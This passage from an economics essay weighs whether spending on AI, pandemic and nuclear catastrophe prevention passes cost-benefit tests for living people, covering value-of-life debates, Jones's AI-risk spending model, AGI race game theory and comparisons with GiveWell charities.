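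When the two authors circulated a draft, Toby Ord raised the related problem that a package can pass the test as a whole while some of its parts fail, and a government should drop those parts. Thornley replied that each measure would plausibly pass on realistic inputs. The itemised costs allow a rough check. On the cautious inputs, the $10 billion for AI and the $10 billion for nuclear weapons would each pay for itself with about one chance in 50,000 of preventing a catastrophe this decade. The pandemic measures cost $300 billion and need about one chance in 1,700. Ord's 3% pandemic risk for the century is roughly 0.3% per decade, so the measures would have to remove nearly a fifth of that risk, or about 8% with the higher VSL and lower discount rate. The true shares are somewhat smaller, because Ord's 3% leaves out pandemics that kill billions but from which humanity recovers.

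It is hard to say whether $300 billion would reduce the risk enough to justify the spending. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* assumes that $25 billion removes 1% of the biological risk. At that rate, $300 billion would remove 12%, which is enough on the generous inputs but too little on the cautious ones. The rate is only an assumption, and returns would probably diminish as spending grew.

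### Evidence on what such measures achieve

For nuclear weapons, at least, Williams and colleagues asked their specialists and superforecasters to forecast how six policies would change the chance that these weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist thought all six together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. The two favourites were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident and plans against them. Specialists expected the network alone to cut the risk by 25%, and superforecasters by 15%.

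The US government can promote these policies but cannot adopt them for other countries. Specialists gave the network a 15% chance of adoption, rising to 25% if somebody spent $500 million promoting it. Superforecasters put the chances at 10% and 18%. By the specialists' estimates, the spending therefore adds ten percentage points to the chance of a 25% cut in the risk, which is an expected cut of 2.5%. If the risk of a full-scale war is about 0.5% per decade, as Ord's figure implies, that is a reduction of 0.013 percentage points, worth about $66 billion to living Americans on the cautious inputs. The superforecasters' estimates give about $32 billion. These figures are crude because they apply forecasts about a war that kills 10 million people to one that kills 5 billion, and they leave out the cost of running the network. But even if they overstate the benefit tenfold, it would still exceed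 the $500 million spent on promotion.

Other nuclear measures might do harm. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that we often do not know whether a proposal would raise or lower overall risk, and that anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis has to acknowledge this. Smaller arsenals would make the worst possible war less deadly, but they might also make war more likely, since deterrence depends partly on the fear that any use of nuclear weapons could escalate into a holocaust. Shulman and Thornley concede that experts disagree about the effects of their nuclear proposals. This uncertainty seems less serious for communication links and safeguards against accidents, which leave deterrence largely intact.

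The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates of biological risk from 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate would fall back to 0.4% if AI companies kept their leading models proprietary and protected them against misuse, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

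In that scenario the safeguards remove about two-thirds of the risk, and companies would bear most of the cost. However, these safeguards differ from the measures that Shulman and Thornley priced, and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is tens of thousands of times smaller than a global catastrophe. The danger from AI may also be less pressing than the experts first thought. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance.

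### An argument from COVID-19

The pandemic measures, the most expensive part of the package, can be defended without predicting an unprecedented disaster. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have struck about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1%. An October 2020 estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual risk of another such pandemic by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%, would therefore be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. The measures would cost about $30 billion a year, and Shulman and Thornley think they would easily reduce the risk by that much.

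The margin is thin, because a cut of 15% would not be enough. But the $16 trillion estimate was based on 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of making a much worse pandemic less likely.

Separate research supports both the frequency and the general conclusion. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) combined records of epidemics since 1600 with the rate of epidemics over the past 20 years, and estimated that one at least as severe as COVID-19 occurs about once every 105 years. They costed a programme to build vaccine factories and stockpile supplies before the next pandemic, so that a country could vaccinate 70% of its population within six months. If the United States did this alone, it would gain $61 billion, or $183 per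 person, compared with waiting for the pandemic to start.

Glennerster and colleagues' analysis of vaccine capacity is a good test of what a government would do for its own living citizens, because it holds the population at its current size and so leaves out benefits to future generations. Its main estimate also leaves out speculative disasters, by assuming that no pandemic will be deadlier than the highest credible estimates for the 1918 flu. The analysis shows that at least some preparation is worth the money by ordinary standards, though it is little evidence that sewage monitoring is worth $122 billion. The COVID-19 argument does not extend to AI or nuclear war, but the measures against those cost so little that they would need to reduce the risk only very slightly to be worth funding.

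### Can the value of a statistical life be applied to mass death?

At $7 million per life, the lives of 330 million Americans would be worth $2.3 quadrillion. This is several times the total wealth of the world and makes little sense as a price for losing everyone. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which estimates the economic damage from various AI disasters, puts human extinction at between $487 trillion and $600 trillion. One of its two methods counts all the world's wealth as lost. The other follows Richard Posner in valuing each life at only $50,000. At that value, the 181,500 American lives would be worth $9 billion before discounting, and the package would cost more than 40 times as much.

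But Shulman and Thornley don't need to put a price on the lives of the whole population. The VSL applies to small changes in risk, and the package reduces each American's risk by about 1 in 18,000 per year. That is close to the changes of about 1 in 10,000 that economists often use to measure the VSL. The VSL can't be applied to large changes in the same way, because at $7 million, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth $700,000 to each person, which most people could not pay.

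*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a method better suited to large risks, estimating what share of their consumption people would give up every year. In its model, a planner acting for the population would give up 70% or more to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction. The share is this high partly because survivors in the model get an indefinitely long and prosperous future with advanced AI. The result therefore cannot confirm the $7 million, but it does not support a price as low as Posner's.

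Another doubt is whether a VSL estimated from wages in dangerous jobs applies to global catastrophes. Those wages reflect what people want in return for a slightly higher chance of dying while their families and country carry on as before. In a catastrophe, many of the people they love would die too, often slowly. People would presumably care at least as much about avoiding that as about avoiding a fatal accident at work. Shulman and Thornley note that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die, and they suggest a higher VSL for nuclear winter and engineered disease too. Glennerster and colleagues report an estimate of the American VSL based on health risks during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is $7.2 million, almost the same as the cautious figure.

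People may not be willing to pay $120 a year for this protection, because they find such disasters hard to take seriously. This is a harder problem, because cost-benefit analysis is supposed to follow what citizens want. A government that applies a rate taken from risky jobs assumes that citizens would want the same protection against catastrophes if they understood the odds. That seems reasonable for a government that already corrects for public ignorance about pollution, but it goes beyond following people's actual choices.

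Health services are often less generous than transport departments. They commonly judge treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life in full health. American analysts often cite a limit of $50,000 per QALY, and the United Kingdom's limit is £20,000 to £30,000. Shulman and Thornley reply that the American figure dates from the 1990s and has no particular moral basis, and that updating it for inflation and economic growth would take it above $100,000. They calculate that at $100,000 per QALY, reducing the risk by 0.1 points is worth about $412 billion, just above the cost. However, that sum includes benefits to Americans not yet born. If about 80% of it goes to living people, as in the main calculation, they gain only $330 billion and the package narrowly fails the cost-benefit test.

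The table gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify spending $400 billion under each standard. For comparison, the total risk of catastrophe is about 1.85% per decade, and Shulman and Thornley think the package would probably cut it by 0.5 percentage points.

| Value placed on saving life | Discount rate | Reduction needed, all Americans | Reduction needed, living Americans only |
|---|---|---|---|
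| $11.8 million per life | 3% | 0.025 points | 0.031 points |
| $7 million per life | 7% | 0.062 points | 0.077 points |
| $100,000 per QALY | 7% | 0.10 points | 0.12 points |
| $50,000 per QALY | 7% | 0.19 points | 0.24 points |
| $50,000 per life (Posner's assumption) | 7% | 8.7 points | 10.8 points |

Using health-care standards instead of transport standards changes how much the package must reduce the risk to be worth funding by a factor of three, or about eight if the discount rate changes too. If the authors' best guess is right, the package meets every standard except Posner's, which it could not meet even by eliminating the risk. If the true effect is 0.1 points, a government that counts only its living citizens should fund the package by transport standards but not by health-care standards.

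### Would voters accept it?

Shulman and Thornley also recommend cost-benefit analysis because voters in a democracy could accept the results. By contrast, a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies. It might also raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and voters would remove it from office. A policy based on what citizens will pay for their own safety rarely goes much beyond what is in their interest. The method is also familiar. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that ignored them. But these precedents concern regulation, and most of the package is public spending,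 which Congress can approve or refuse without any such test.

Ord thinks this contrast is unfair to longtermists, who do not propose such sacrifices. In *The Precipice* he suggests that the world might eventually spend 1% of its output on protecting humanity's future. That is more than the package, which would take less than 0.2% of American output a year, but it would not be ruinous. He also denies that leaders act undemocratically when they go further than public opinion, as some did to end slavery. Thornley answers that a policy becomes unacceptable only if it exceeds what citizens would pay by both a large factor and a large amount. On that reading, the argument rules out extreme policies that almost nobody advocates, but still allows a government to spend considerably more than its citizens would pay.

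Ord adds that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad, for reasons that can lie in the past as well as the future. For example, people who see humanity as a partnership between generations may feel a special duty not to be the generation that ends it. Ord favours a broad definition of longtermism and is inclined to count these people as longtermists, but their reason does not depend on how many people are still to come. Thornley accepts that such arguments can be compelling, but objects that they cannot be used to work out how much risk a measure must remove per $1 billion to deserve funding. Cost-benefit analysis gives a figure, even if its inputs are shaky. Someone moved by the partnership between generations can treat the spending it justifies as a minimum and argue for more.

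Ord's most practical complaint is that the method persuades civil servants but bores or repels many voters and politicians. Thornley does not really dispute this. He wants campaigners to support only policies that would pass the test, but they can defend those policies in whatever language persuades people.

Even a policy that benefits nearly everyone can lack people to campaign for it. A campaigner for pandemic prevention bears the full burden of the effort but receives only one 330-millionth of the national benefit. Shulman and Thornley put US spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, a tenth of what their pandemic measures would cost each year, and found that it had risen little since. One law added about $2 billion for preventing pandemics, but Congress cut another $2.7 billion for that purpose from the bill that became the Inflation Reduction Act. The administration that requested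 the $88.2 billion left office in January 2025. Progress on nuclear weapons has been fragile too. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, the treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons, but only until February 2026, and the treaty did not allow a second extension.

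## What if people care only about themselves or a small group?

With the cautious inputs, the $400 billion package costs each American about $1,200 and gives them protection worth nearly $2,000. An American who cares about nobody else should therefore be glad if the government buys it. It doesn't follow that this person should give up an evening to campaign for it or voluntarily pay for any of it, because one person's effort barely changes the risk.

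### What selfish people should want done together

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, works out how much a society of purely selfish people should spend on making AI safer. Jones, a Stanford economist, uses a model with one typical person, who has an income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. After about ten years the person faces a single risk, δ(x), that AI kills everyone, and higher spending makes that risk smaller. A survivor enjoys the rest of their life, which is worth V. The person chooses the x that maximises

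u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u(c) is the well-being they get from consumption now and β marks down later well-being slightly. At the best level of spending,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is how much one more dollar of consumption would add to well-being. The right side is how much the same dollar would add if spent on safety, which is the resulting reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the life at stake. As long as the right side is larger, the person should move money from consumption to safety.

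Rearranging gives a formula for s, the share of income that should go on safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones takes low values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ. For v he divides $10 million per life by average American consumption of $56,000 and gets about 180. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8%, so people should spend roughly 1.8% of their income on reducing the risk, even without counting any benefit to future generations.

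In Jones's more detailed model, the baseline risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter, leaving 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of income every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of income.

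In 33.1% of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Making spending five times less effective than in the baseline is enough to produce this result, as is lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1%.

### A problem with the units

The 15.8% is inconsistent with the value of life that Jones starts from. Someone who consumes $56,000 a year and gives up 15.8% of it for ten years pays about $88,000. This lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

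The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, whose figures Jones repeated in slides that August. The draft measures the value of a life in years of consumption, which gives 180, but measures income and spending in ten-year periods. In ten-year units the value should be 18. The correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so each baseline result belongs to a risk ten times as large as the one Jones attaches to it:

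| Risk of extinction over the decade | Best spending in the draft | Best spending with consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of income a year | zero |
| 1% | 15.8% | zero |
| 5% | not given | 8.3% |
| 10% | not given | 15.8% |

With consistent units, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. The average across the simulations would fall well below 8%, and the best amount to spend would be zero in more of them. The rough formula's 1.8% becomes 0.18% of income a year for ten years, or about $56 billion a year for the United States. Selfish people who think AI has a 5% or 10% chance of killing them within the decade should still want very large spending. Those who put the risk at 1% should want any spending only if money reduces the risk more effectively than Jones's baseline assumes.

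### What would the money buy?

In the August slides, Jones said that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of American output, is straightforward to justify. By a simple calculation that does not use his model, and valuing a life at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 34,000. Jones's own baseline implies a cut of only about 0.001 points. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to cut the risk by at least 0.1 points, whereas Jones's baseline implies a cut of less than 0.005 points for the same money. The comparison is loose because their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, but a gap of more than twenty times matters more than any dispute over the value of a life.

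Neither figure rests on much evidence. In his conference paper *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks beside the 0.01 in the rough formula. He points out that this value implies spending about $1,000 per person, while the baseline implies about $13,800. Much of the difference comes from η, which is 0.01 in the rough formula but 0.275 at the baseline's best level of spending. He also doubts the surveys behind the estimates of risk, partly because experts may be overconfident. For comparison, he notes that the United States spends 0.6–1.2% of its output on limiting climate change, a danger with more predictable trends.

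Not all of Lashkari's doubts are reasons to spend less. People who dislike unknown probabilities might choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible estimate of the risk, and they would probably spend more than Jones's average person.

Many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of having increased it, and a commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a thousandfold) feared that spending $100 billion a year could do net harm. The economist Joshua Gans doubts that there is anything effective to spend it on. His *I think we will be ok* argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that its economic value prevents this. That claim is too strong, since research on how to control such systems might succeed, but nobody can yet say how much risk a given sum would remove.

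### What people pay in practice

Asteroid defence shows how much a country has paid to prevent extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that the United States has halved the risk from asteroids for at most $3 billion, partly by funding a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path. By her figures, this lowers the chance that an asteroid devastates the country within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. The spending therefore implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

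Chevalier's estimate treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. Counting only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still low. She suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may be unable to judge very small probabilities. A 2023 survey supports the second explanation, since 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% opposed it.

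A third explanation is that the benefits go to everyone, whoever pays. Jones uses COVID-19 as a benchmark because Americans gave up about 4% of national income to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. Chevalier contrasts COVID-19 with asteroid defence. People who stayed at home protected themselves most of all, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. But a country that deflects an asteroid, or prevents an AI system from killing everyone, cannot keep the protection for itself.

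### How large must a group be to pay alone?

A group gains by paying for the whole package if its members' combined benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost. Dividing that cost by the benefit per person gives the size of the smallest group that gains.

| Inputs | Benefit per person | Smallest group that gains |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 0.1-point cut, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $1,980 | 202 million people |
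| Shulman and Thornley's preferred: 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million, 3% | $24,400 | 16 million people |

On the cautious inputs, the United States gains by paying alone, but Japan, with fewer than 125 million people, does not. On the preferred inputs, the Netherlands, with about 18 million people, is just large enough to gain, and Norway is too small. These results use American VSLs. Chevalier reports that European estimates are about half as large, and using them doubles the population a country needs, which leaves the Netherlands too small. With American VSLs, counting only people already alive raises the required population by about a quarter, to roughly 250 million on the cautious inputs and 20 million on the preferred ones.

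Smaller groups would get protection worth far less than they spend. A city of a million people that spent $400 billion would get protection worth between $2 billion and $24 billion, and a family of four that spent the same amount would get between $8,000 and $98,000. For each dollar spent, a person acting alone would get protection worth one 202-millionth of a dollar on the cautious inputs and one 16-millionth on the preferred ones. Even someone with $500 billion would have to give up 80% of it to lower their own risk of death by less than 0.3 percentage points.

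The less a measure costs, the smaller the group that would gain by paying for it alone. Earlier forecasts implied that spending $500 million to promote a secure communications network between nuclear-armed states would give Americans benefits of $32 billion to $66 billion. At that rate, a group of 2.5 million to 5 million Americans would be large enough to gain by funding the whole campaign.

Even a little concern for outsiders also matters a lot, because there are so many of them. Someone who gives every other person alive 1/40 of the weight they give themselves in effect counts about 200 million people, which is enough to make the whole package worth its cost on the cautious inputs. On the preferred inputs, a weight of 1/500 is enough. Before applying the weight, both calculations value protecting a foreigner at the same rate as protecting an American, so anyone who uses lower values for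 poorer countries needs to give outsiders more weight. Even so, the case for the package fails only for people who are almost completely selfish, or almost completely indifferent to everyone outside a small group.

### Wanting a policy and working for it

If Congress funds the package and taxpayers share the cost equally, each American gains about $765 after tax on the cautious inputs and about $23,000 on the preferred ones. Suppose that campaigning for the package costs one citizen $1,000 in time and money. On the cautious inputs, a selfish citizen should not campaign even if doing so guaranteed success. On the preferred inputs, they should campaign only if doing so raised the chance of success by more than four percentage points, which hardly anyone outside the government could do. They can still sincerely tell a pollster that they want the package, because answering is free.

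Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. Jones leaves it out by assuming everyone spends the same amount. Taxation makes that assumption reasonable within a country once the government has decided to act, but somebody still has to persuade it to act.

Slight altruism can give someone reason to campaign for the package. Suppose a citizen gives each compatriot a thousandth of the weight they give themselves. On the cautious inputs, the package is worth about $250 billion to all Americans after its cost, which this citizen counts as $250 million. If campaigning has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the package adopted, it is worth $2,500 to them, more than twice what it costs. Campaigning is therefore worthwhile for this citizen, though it would not be for someone completely selfish.

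### Coalitions of countries

No world government exists to tax countries that refuse to pay. Chevalier warns that if rich countries pay for research on AI safety, others may wait for the results. She finds the same pattern in asteroid defence, where the United States and Europe do nearly all the spending. A country that would gain even by paying alone is in a weak bargaining position, because the others know it has good reason to pay without them.

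More expensive measures give large countries a reason to insist on sharing the cost. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious inputs, it is worth about $646 billion to the United States, which therefore should not fund it alone. If the European Union's 450 million people value their lives at half the American rate, it is worth about $445 billion to them. The combined benefit is about $1.09 trillion, so both would gain slightly more than they pay if they divided the cost in proportion to their benefits. If either refuses to contribute, the other should refuse too, so neither can hope to benefit for free.

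Countries do sometimes cooperate on such projects. Chevalier notes that the European Space Agency designed a mission to study the results of the American asteroid test, and that American scientists are taking part. But nobody profits from failing to deflect an asteroid, and these projects cost far less than the measures for AI.

### Racing towards a shared disaster

Money spent on safety research can lower the risk whatever other countries do. Holding back a dangerous technology may achieve nothing if a rival goes ahead. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work that humans can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system works as intended and that state wins a prize worth V, while with probability 1 − π it goes wrong and both states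 suffer a loss D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

- **First to deploy:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Second:** −(1 − π)D

Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better than coming second whenever πV is larger than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the cost is 1, the chance of success is 90% and each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Going first is then better than coming second if the prize is above 1.1, but a state can expect to benefit from deploying only if the prize is above 12.2. Between these values, each state rushes to deploy a system that it expects will make it worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If each state would lose 1,000, the lower limit stays at 1.1 and the upper one rises to about 112. A nuclear standoff is different because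 a state that does not attack can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

This result depends on each state being certain that its rival will deploy. If the prize is 5, going first is worth −6.5 and coming second −10, but both states get 0 if neither deploys. Each should therefore race if it expects the other to race, and wait if it expects the other to wait. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and conclude that states can cooperate to control superintelligent AI. With a prize of 20, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Going first is now worth 7, so each state does better by racing whether or not the other does. But if both race and each is equally likely to win, each can expect an average of −1.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get if neither raced.

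The upper limit of 12.2 separates the two games, and it rises as the catastrophe gets worse. A worse catastrophe therefore cannot stop a state from deploying when it is sure its rival will, but it can make mutual restraint stable. Tan reports a similar finding from Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the choice before a race begins. In that model, stable cooperation is possible when the risk from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of going first. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also found that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

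Tan's model also assumes that if a state holds back, a rival will win the race and deploy at once, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would use the extra time for testing, holding back makes everyone safer, and the expected loss from disaster is no longer the same either way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing greatly increases the risks even for the likely winner, and that the first to build AGI may not gain a decisive advantage. If so, racing is a mistake even for a government that counts only its own citizens.

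However, people who believe they are more cautious than their rivals have a reason to go first rather than slow down. In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each thinks that the danger will come whether or not it slows down and that it may be safer than its competitors. In Tan's example, a state that puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 80% gains a further 10 from going first. Both states can believe they are the safer one, but at most one can be right, and the motive to go first grows with the severity of the catastrophe.

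Tan proposes changing the payoffs. Regulators could require developers to deposit money that they lose if they deploy a system without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from the catastrophe to remove the incentive to deploy too early. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much if the catastrophe is global ruin, although smaller deposits would help. States could also agree to share the prize. In the example above, the state that comes second would have to receive about 48% of it. Inspections could reassure both sides while AGI is still distant, but might trigger a last-minute rush if they revealed that one side was about to succeed.

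### Does greater danger weaken the motive to prevent it?

Growing danger might be expected to make selfish people more willing to act. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that it may do the reverse. Let M be the yearly chance of human extinction and m a person's yearly chance of dying from anything else. A selfish person can enjoy a benefit t years from now only if they are still alive, so they multiply its value by

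[(1 − M)(1 − m)]<sup>t</sup>

A higher M makes every later benefit count for less. Prevention costs money now and brings its benefits later, so Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to see extinction as more likely have less incentive to invest in avoiding it.

The effect remains for someone who cares about their family as a whole. If births exactly replace deaths, they can ignore their own mortality, because children carry the family on after a parent dies, and the weight becomes (1 − M)<sup>t</sup>. Extinction still matters to them because it would leave nobody to carry the family on.

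The discount is only part of the calculation, because the same proportional cut removes more risk when the danger is larger. Suppose that each year a selfish person has a 2% chance of an ordinary death and a 0.2% chance of dying in an extinction. They can expect to live about 45 more years, and permanently cutting the extinction risk by a tenth would add about five months. If the extinction risk were twice as high, the same proportional cut would add about eight months. The value of such a cut to a selfish person starts to fall only when the extinction risk exceeds the risk of death from all other causes combined.

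The paradox is stronger for people who care about their descendants. At a yearly extinction risk of 0.2%, a family of constant size can expect to last 500 years, and cutting that risk by a tenth adds about 56 years. At twice the risk, the same cut adds only 28, because the remaining risk is likely to end the family's future sooner. This calculation assumes that the danger continues forever. In Jones's model, where people face the danger only once, the best amount to spend generally rises with the risk. Growiec and Prettner also make an exception for people who believe that a particular measure will work, because those people can support the measure and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time.

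Ordinary impatience is probably a larger obstacle. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of about 33% a year, though the results varied widely with the context. An extinction risk of 0.2% a year adds almost nothing to that rate. If Americans applied the 33% rate to the $400 billion package and kept the other inputs cautious, protection that arrived in ten years would be worth about $225 to each of them, far less than their $1,200 share of the cost. With a 0.5-point cut in risk and a value of $11.8 million per life, it would be worth about $1,900 each, which is still more than the cost.

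## Is it the best use of a donor's money if only living people count?

The US government can justify paying about $7 million per American life saved. But a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible, wherever they are, has to compare catastrophe prevention with the best charities, some of which save a life for a few thousand dollars.

### Bed nets and the $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley's low assumption is that their package takes 0.1 percentage points off the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people. It would then save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. On their better estimate of 0.5 points, it would save 25 million at $16,000 each.

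GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, does better than either figure. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives the average cost per life saved of the programmes it funded in 2022–2024:

- **Vitamin A supplements:** $3,500
- **Preventive malaria medicine:** $4,000
- **Cash incentives for childhood vaccination:** $4,500
- **Mosquito nets:** $5,500

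Even the nets save about 15 times as many lives per dollar as the package under the low assumption, and three times as many under the better estimate.

These charities could not spend $400 billion at such prices. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so preventing every malaria death for a decade at $5,500 each would take only $33 billion. But a single donor gives far less than that, and the charities can still use more money. GiveWell expects to grant over $1 billion to programmes outside malaria in 2027 and thinks it could grant more with additional funding. It directed only about $430 million to all its programmes in 2025, according to the figures in its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026).

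A donor can also fund only the most cost-effective parts of the package. The $10 billion for AI would do more good than the nets if it had at least one chance in 2,750 of preventing a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people. To pass the government's test, it needed only one chance in 50,000. The $300 billion for pandemics would have to save 55 million lives to match the nets. By Ord's estimates, the risk from engineered pandemics is about 0.3% per decade, or at most 24 million expected deaths. The pandemic measures would therefore save fewer lives than the nets even if they removed that entire risk, unless they also prevented tens of millions of deaths in smaller outbreaks.

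Favouring one's own country makes the package look better. At $16,000 per life saved, it is a better use of money than the nets for an American who values a foreigner's life at less than about 2% of a compatriot's.

### Lewis's estimate

In 2018, Lewis worked out how much it costs to save a year of life for people already alive by reducing the risk of extinction. He spread his 1% risk for the century evenly, at 0.01% per year, and put the cost of the project that removes a hundredth of that yearly risk at $1 billion a year. One year's spending therefore reduces the risk by one in a million. With 247 billion years of life at stake, this saves 247,000 years at about $4,000 each. Lewis's own figure for the reduction in risk is slightly larger, and gives 330,000 years at about $3,000 each.

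When he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the cost per life-year ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is probably higher than the simple result because the money hardly reduces the risk in some simulations, which makes each year saved very expensive. A donor who wants to save the most years in expectation should divide the cost by the expected number of years, so $3,000 to $4,000 is the better guide.

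Either figure is good value by the standards of health services in rich countries, which often pay $50,000 for a year of healthy life. But if a $5,500 donation for nets saves a child who lives another 58 years, each year costs about $95. That would make the nets about 40 times as cost-effective as Lewis's project on the simple calculation, and almost 100 times on his mean.

Several readers thought Lewis far too pessimistic. One commenter on Lewis's post estimated the cost of reducing the risk from AI at $125 per life, whereas Lewis's inputs imply about $130,000. Both assume that $1 billion removes 1% of a risk, but the commenter applies that reduction to a 10% risk spread over 50 years, while Lewis applies it to a single year's risk of 0.01%. The commenter's risk is 20 times as high per year, and the protection lasts 50 times as long, which accounts for the thousandfold gap. The value of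 a donation therefore depends on whether the work has a lasting effect, as a research discovery might, or has to be paid for again every year, as wastewater monitoring does.

### Lifland's comparison

In 2022 Eli Lifland, now a forecaster with the AI Futures Project, compared reducing several risks with distributing bed nets, which then cost about $4,500 per life saved. He counted only people alive now.

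| Risk | Money spent | Risk removed | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $3 billion | 1% of a 10% risk of killing 8 billion | 8 million | $375 |
| Engineered pandemics, published estimate | $250 billion | 1% of a 3% risk of killing 8 billion | 2.4 million | $104,000 |
| Engineered pandemics, Lifland's best guess | about $2.4 billion (implied) | the same | 2.4 million | $1,000 |
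| Nuclear war | $25 billion | 1% of a 40% risk of killing 5 billion | 20 million | $1,250 |

For AI, Lifland started from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. 80,000 Hours did not make clear how long the spending had to last, so he guessed 30 years. It also did not make clear whether 1% meant a hundredth of the risk or a whole percentage point, so he chose a hundredth, the more cautious reading. The 10% risk he used is Ord's figure. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI this century was 0.38%. Using that figure instead would raise the cost to about $9,900 per life, twice that of the nets.

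The figure for pandemics depends even more on judgement. Lifland began with the published estimate, which its authors called conservative. He thought the true cost might be 10 to 100 times lower and chose 100, partly because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics. For nuclear war he assumed a cost only ten times lower than the published one for pandemics. If he had also used a factor of ten for pandemics, preventing them would cost about $10,000 per life saved. Preventing nuclear war would cost $10,000 per life too if the chance of a full-scale war this century were 5%, as Ord thinks, instead of 40%. Both would then save fewer lives per dollar than the nets.

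Lifland concluded that, if future people aren't counted, work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as the alternatives, give or take a factor of 10 to 100. He also listed animal welfare, at the equivalent of $450 per human life, which matters to donors who also care about living animals.

### Food for a year without harvests

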